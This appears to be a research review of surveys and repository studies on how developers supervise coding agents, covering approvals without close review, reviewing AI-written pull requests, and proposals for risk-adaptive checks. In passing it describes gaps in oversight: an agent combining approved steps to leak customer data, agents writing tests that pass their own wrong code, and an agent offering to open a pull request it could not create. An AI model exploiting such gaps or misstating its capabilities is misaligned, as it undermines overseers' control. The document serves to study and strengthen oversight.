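Developers who said they reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving their agents' actions. About half of all respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The gap could easily be due to chance, but the groups, with about 100 people in each, were too small to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

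Developers who compared the old and new code line by line were less likely to approve four types of action without careful review: reading secrets, accessing personal or customer data, changing production settings, and running destructive commands. These are among the highest-stakes actions, so this is some of the survey's best evidence of developers checking more carefully when the risk is higher. Wu and colleagues suggest that a line-by-line comparison gives people something concrete to check. With an approval request, they have to predict the effect of an action that has not happened yet.

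### Differences between developers and between tasks

Wu and colleagues also asked how much autonomy respondents gave their agents in 11 kinds of work, on a scale from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Some 53% of developers chose 4 or 5 for testing, compared with 39% for security and compliance and 34% for planning. Average differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between developers explained 27.6%.

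This resembles Wright and Mock's experiment, in which auditors divided the same hours differently for the same client. How much an agent's work is checked seems to depend more on who is supervising it than on what the agent is doing. But the remaining 70% of the variation includes differences in how each developer treats different tasks. If one developer supervises security work more closely than documentation and another does the reverse, the two tasks could get the same supervision on average even though both developers treat them differently.

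Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more freedom also checked the agents' actions more carefully or added safeguards, either of which could make the extra freedom reasonable. Greater autonomy went with more frequent approval without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons, and was not significantly associated with the use of safeguards in any of 110 comparisons.

Developers who knew about the dangers were not more careful in approving actions either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how long and how often people had used agents. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, also reported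 more approval without close review than other respondents for six of the seven types of action.

Taken at face value, these two results suggest that developers check less when the risk is higher, but there are other explanations. A team that builds medical devices may let an agent act freely in a test environment because it has strict checks later. Some people also tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire offers, and would therefore report safety-critical work, knowledge of incidents and careless approval together. Wu and colleagues still found the association between knowledge of incidents and approval after they removed the 12 people who gave the same answer for all seven types of action, which makes this second explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

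### Self-reports and records of approval

All of these figures are self-reported. Wu and colleagues asked about the past month or the most recent typical one, and few people can remember how closely they read a request they approved three weeks ago. Respondents may also want to look careful. If so, the true share who required approval before risky actions is probably below 63%, and the share who often approved without close review is probably above 64%.

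Developers can be wrong about their own work even just after doing it. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) describes a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks with early-2025 tools. They expected AI to make them faster but took 19% longer.

A survey answer also leaves unclear what the practice involves. "Extra human review for high-risk changes" could mean that a security specialist spends an afternoon on one change in ten, or that a colleague clicks "approve" on one in a hundred. A record would show which changes got the extra review and how long it took, which is why audit researchers give more weight to answers taken from working papers than from memory. Only a fifth of the developers in the survey logged or audited their agents' actions, so most may have no such record.

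The sample adds some uncertainty because Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions. They removed 251 mainly because people had finished too quickly, and they acknowledge that they may have discarded some honest answers and kept some fraudulent ones. They also did not ask whether developers had approved certain actions in advance through a list in the agent's settings. The 64% is not a count of mistakes, since approving a familiar, harmless command without reading it closely can be sensible.

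Companies that sell coding agents can observe approvals directly. Wu and colleagues cite a February 2026 Anthropic report based on millions of sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. This suggests that as people gain experience, they move from checking each action beforehand to watching the agent and stepping in. In the survey, 57% of respondents said they watched their agent's output and intervened when necessary.

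Whether watching an agent is as safe as approving its actions depends on whether the actions can be undone. A developer who sees an agent editing the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version, but one who sees it send customer records to an outside server is too late. Automatic approval therefore means uniformly light checking of any action that nobody can undo, however attentively the developer watches. The trend with experience also doesn't show whether users treat high-stakes actions differently from low-stakes ones. To find out, researchers would need approval rates for each type of action, and ideally the time each user spent before deciding.

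Bhati describes another set of records, Stanford's SWE-chat, which covers 6,000 real sessions with coding agents. Users corrected, interrupted or otherwise pushed back in 44% of their turns, and only 44% of the code agents wrote ended up in the users' saved changes. These users were not accepting everything, but people can push back because an agent misunderstood the task, without having thought about risk. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of respondents had stepped in because the agent misunderstood or headed in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Risky commands may also be rarer than misunderstandings.

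### Which changes reviewers would accept

The clearest evidence that people adjust their checking to the risk comes from a survey on code review. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with code-review experience in 31 countries. About three-quarters had reviewed at least ten pull requests written largely by AI. Respondents said how likely they were to accept each of eight kinds of change without asking for more explanation, given that it had passed the project's automated tests. They answered separately for changes by people and changes by AI.

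| Kind of change | Likely to accept if a person wrote it | Likely to accept if AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79% | 62% |
| Restructuring that should not change behaviour | 52% | 20% |
| Performance | 23% | 12% |
| Code that runs several operations at once | 12% | 11% |
| Complex new features | 12% | 8% |
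| Login and security | 8% | 5% |

The kind of change affected reviewers' willingness much more than whether a human or an AI wrote it. For AI-written changes, willingness was 68 percentage points lower for security changes than for cleanup, while the largest gap between human and AI authors was 33 points. Reviewers evidently intend to treat agents' work differently depending on the kind of change.

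AI authorship made the most difference for restructuring. Restructured code is meant to do exactly what it did before, but automated tests confirm this only for the behaviour they cover. Reviewers seem willing to trust a colleague that the rest is unchanged, but not an agent.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the changes were hypothetical and labeled by kind, whereas a real pull request may mix a cleanup with a change to the login code. Respondents also saw all eight kinds in one list, which encourages them to draw distinctions. A reviewer who asks for no explanation of a change may still take time to read it. The question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned additional human explanation, so Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps between authors as upper limits. The differences between kinds of change do not depend on that comparison.

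### What reviewers defer or refuse

Reviewers first decide whether to spend time on a change, based mainly on how much work the review will be. Rahman and colleagues asked respondents what made them postpone or skip an AI-written pull request. The most common reason was a vague or generic description (65%), followed by a very large change not divided into parts (51%) and missing tests for a change in behaviour (51%). Only 8% said they tried to review all pull requests fairly regardless of such problems.

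These criteria overlap with risk, since large and untested changes are more likely to contain errors, but they can also conflict with it. Suppose an agent submits two pull requests. One reformats 2,000 lines of documentation and has a vague description. The other changes three lines of the login code and has a clear description and passing tests. Many reviewers would put off the first, though it is harmless, and start on the second right away, though it could let strangers into the system. That is fine if they then examine the login change closely, as the answers about security changes suggest they would, but dangerous if its tidy presentation makes them less careful.

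Few reviewers refused AI-written changes outright. When they suspected a newcomer of submitting AI output and moving on, 56% of reviewers wanted the newcomer to show they understood the change before review, and 13% would close what looked like unedited AI output.

Respondents also said what they would change about their teams' guidelines. In a third of the 171 usable answers, they asked for evidence suited to the kind of change, such as a plan for undoing a database change. In about 15%, they wanted risky changes sent to a particular person, such as a security owner who would approve anything that touches permissions. These answers suggest that many teams had no such rules yet.

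### Stricter review for AI-written code

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports more survey answers, this time about the evidence reviewers want before they approve a change. The survey is evidently the same one, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

| | Changes by people | Changes by AI |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 53% | 16% |
| Main ground for approval: tests cover the risky behaviour | 41% | 24% |
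| Main ground for approval: reviewer can reason through all critical cases | 29% | 55% |
| If one part remains uncertain: block the change | 19% | 44% |
| If one part remains uncertain: approve and note the doubt | 20% | 6% |

For AI-written code, reviewers relied less on whether tests were present and more on their own reasoning. One reason is that an agent often writes the tests too. If the agent gets a discount rule wrong, it can write a test that checks for the wrong price, and the code will pass.

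Reviewers reported using about three methods of checking in both cases, but they used different ones. More of them ran or inspected tests (65% compared with 52%) or rewrote part of the logic (21% compared with 11%). They were also twice as likely to stop a review because nobody clearly owned the change. To address this, a third wanted the submitter to include a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change".

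This responds to who wrote the code, which is only a rough guide to risk. If agents make more mistakes than people, reviewing all their work more strictly puts more effort where there are more errors, but it does not separate an agent's dangerous changes from its harmless ones. Once agents write most of a project's code, a rule to be strict with AI means that most changes get the same heavy checking. Written policies have a similar limitation. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share and review code. About three-quarters of those policies required human involvement and half required contributors to disclose their use of AI, requirements that apply to the author regardless of how risky the change is.

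Reviewers may also be less strict in practice than they say. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Singh and co-authors asked 385 developers to accept or reject revisions labelled as the work of a person or an AI. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. This suggests that any extra care they took with complex code was not enough. It does not show that they ignored the risk, because they may have looked harder and still missed the errors.

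### Repository records

Public repositories record some of what reviewers did. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) covers 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents had produced by August 2025. It includes review details for 33,596 of them, from projects with more than 100 GitHub stars.

Those 33,596 pull requests have 28,875 formal review verdicts, such as approvals or requests for changes, so at least 14% of the pull requests received no verdict. The share is higher if some received several. Rahman and colleagues also cite repository research by Duma and co-authors, who found that many AI-written pull requests get no review. When these pull requests are reviewed, other AI agents do a substantial part of the reviewing, and people often steer the agent instead of independently checking its code.

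Comments on specific lines of code are rarer still. Li and colleagues count 19,450 of them. Haider and Zimmermann analysed the same number and traced them to 3,177 agent-written pull requests. If these are the same comments, fewer than one in ten of the pull requests Li and colleagues examined received any, and those that did received about six on average.

Attention to agents' work was therefore very uneven, so these projects did not check all of it heavily. Reviewers could have matched their checking to risk by approving trivial changes without comment and discussing dangerous ones, but the pattern would fit equally well if some projects were strict and others lax. The dataset includes the purpose and the changed lines of each pull request, so a researcher could compare security fixes with documentation changes in the same project. The other 96% of the pull requests come from less popular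 projects, which may have fewer reviewers.

### Longer conversations about AI-written code

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 278,790 review conversations about specific pieces of code from 300 GitHub projects. When a person began the review, conversations about AI-written code had 11.8% more comments than those about human-written code. There are several reasons to doubt that this difference means people examine agents' work more closely.

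The difference is small in absolute terms. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so 11.8% more is about one extra comment in every five conversations. Some of the extra comments came from the agents. In one conversation, an agent offered to open a separate pull request, but when the reviewer asked where it was, the agent said it could not create one. That conversation ran to 16 turns, and at least some of them were about what the agent could do, not about the code.

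Questions meant to understand a change also made up a smaller share of people's opening comments on AI-written code (17%) than on human-written code (31%). Reviewers may see little point in asking an agent why it did something. On AI-written code, they more often proposed a correction without explaining what was wrong.

Only 6,519 of the conversations involved people reviewing AI-written code, which the researchers identified by the account that submitted it. If a developer used an agent but submitted the code under their own name, it counted as human-written, which would make the comparison less accurate. The study also covers only code that somebody commented on. A project could discuss a few of an agent's changes at length, merge all the others unread, and still appear diligent on average. Zhong and colleagues did not compare risky changes with safe ones, so their result doesn't favor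 any of the three patterns.

Handing some code review to AI speeds up the process but does not clearly improve it. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects as they adopted AI reviewers. In two of the three groups of projects, reviews that an AI agent started, or that involved several agents, reached a decision faster than reviews by people alone. Most combinations of people and AI also had more warning signs of poor review, such as very large changes or repeated reliance on the same reviewer.

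Part of the gain in speed may arise because the researchers divided the waiting time by the size of the change. If two pull requests each wait one day, the one with 2,000 lines scores ten times better than the one with 200. Reviews involving agents tended to cover larger changes, so they could look faster even if nobody waited any less. The warning signs are also limited, because they describe the review process and not the number of errors that got through.

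### More code than reviewers can read

Checking all code thoroughly becomes harder as agents produce more of it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 78% of reviewers reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

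Bhati cites Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They estimate that autonomous agents raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, but the number of software releases by only 30%, so commits per release more than doubled. Bhati concludes that the bottleneck has moved from writing code to later stages, including review and testing.

The figures show that output grew faster than finished software. A shortage of review time could explain the gap, but developers may also be saving their work in smaller pieces or using agents for experiments they never meant to release.

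A shortage of review time can lead to either of two patterns. A reviewer with half the time per change can skim everything, or can skip the safe changes and read the dangerous ones as carefully as before. The surveys give some support to both. Reviewers distinguish sharply between kinds of change when asked to, yet many developers approve code and actions they have not properly examined.

### Proposals to match review to risk

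Bhati argues that teams should choose the second course and make review "risk-adaptive". A high-risk change might need automated security checks, tests written by both people and agents, approval from the code's owner, and a trial release to a small share of users. A documentation change might need very little review. Bhati's paper synthesizes other research and includes no new experiments, and Bhati presents the framework as something for others to test.

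The argument for using different kinds of evidence for different risks is that it would save human attention for the changes that need it, and that the two simpler policies both fail. Requiring a person to read every line means agents can deliver code no faster than people can read it. A second AI model could approve the code instead, but it may miss the same errors as the first, so the team would have little independent evidence that the code works.

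Wu and colleagues propose a similar approach for actions, in which low-risk ones would go ahead automatically, risky ones would need approval, and certain others would never be allowed. The request for approval would show which files or resources an action would affect. They list as an open question whether these previews lead to better decisions or only to more confidence. They also want agents to make mistakes easy to undo, which lowers the stakes and so makes lighter checking reasonable.

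Permissions could go out of date like last year's risk ratings. Wu and colleagues point out that many agents set permissions for a whole session or project. A developer might let an agent run commands freely while it tests a small program, then ask it in the same session to repair the customer database. The permission was sensible for the first task, but it still applies to the second unless the developer remembers to withdraw it. Setting permissions by type of action would help, but the types are broad, so permission to delete a temporary folder could also allow an agent to delete the only backup.

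Rating each action separately can also miss a danger that comes from combining actions. A task may require an agent to read a file of customer addresses and connect to an outside service. Each step can look acceptable to the developer who approves it, but together they let the agent leak the addresses.

To compare session-wide permissions fairly with permissions that depend on risk, researchers could randomly assign developers to one or the other and include a few harmful actions in a safe copy of their working environment. They could then count how many harmful actions each group stopped and how much time it spent on approvals. Some of the harmful actions would need to be ones the system had labelled as routine, because a developer who trusts the labels has no reason to look at those.
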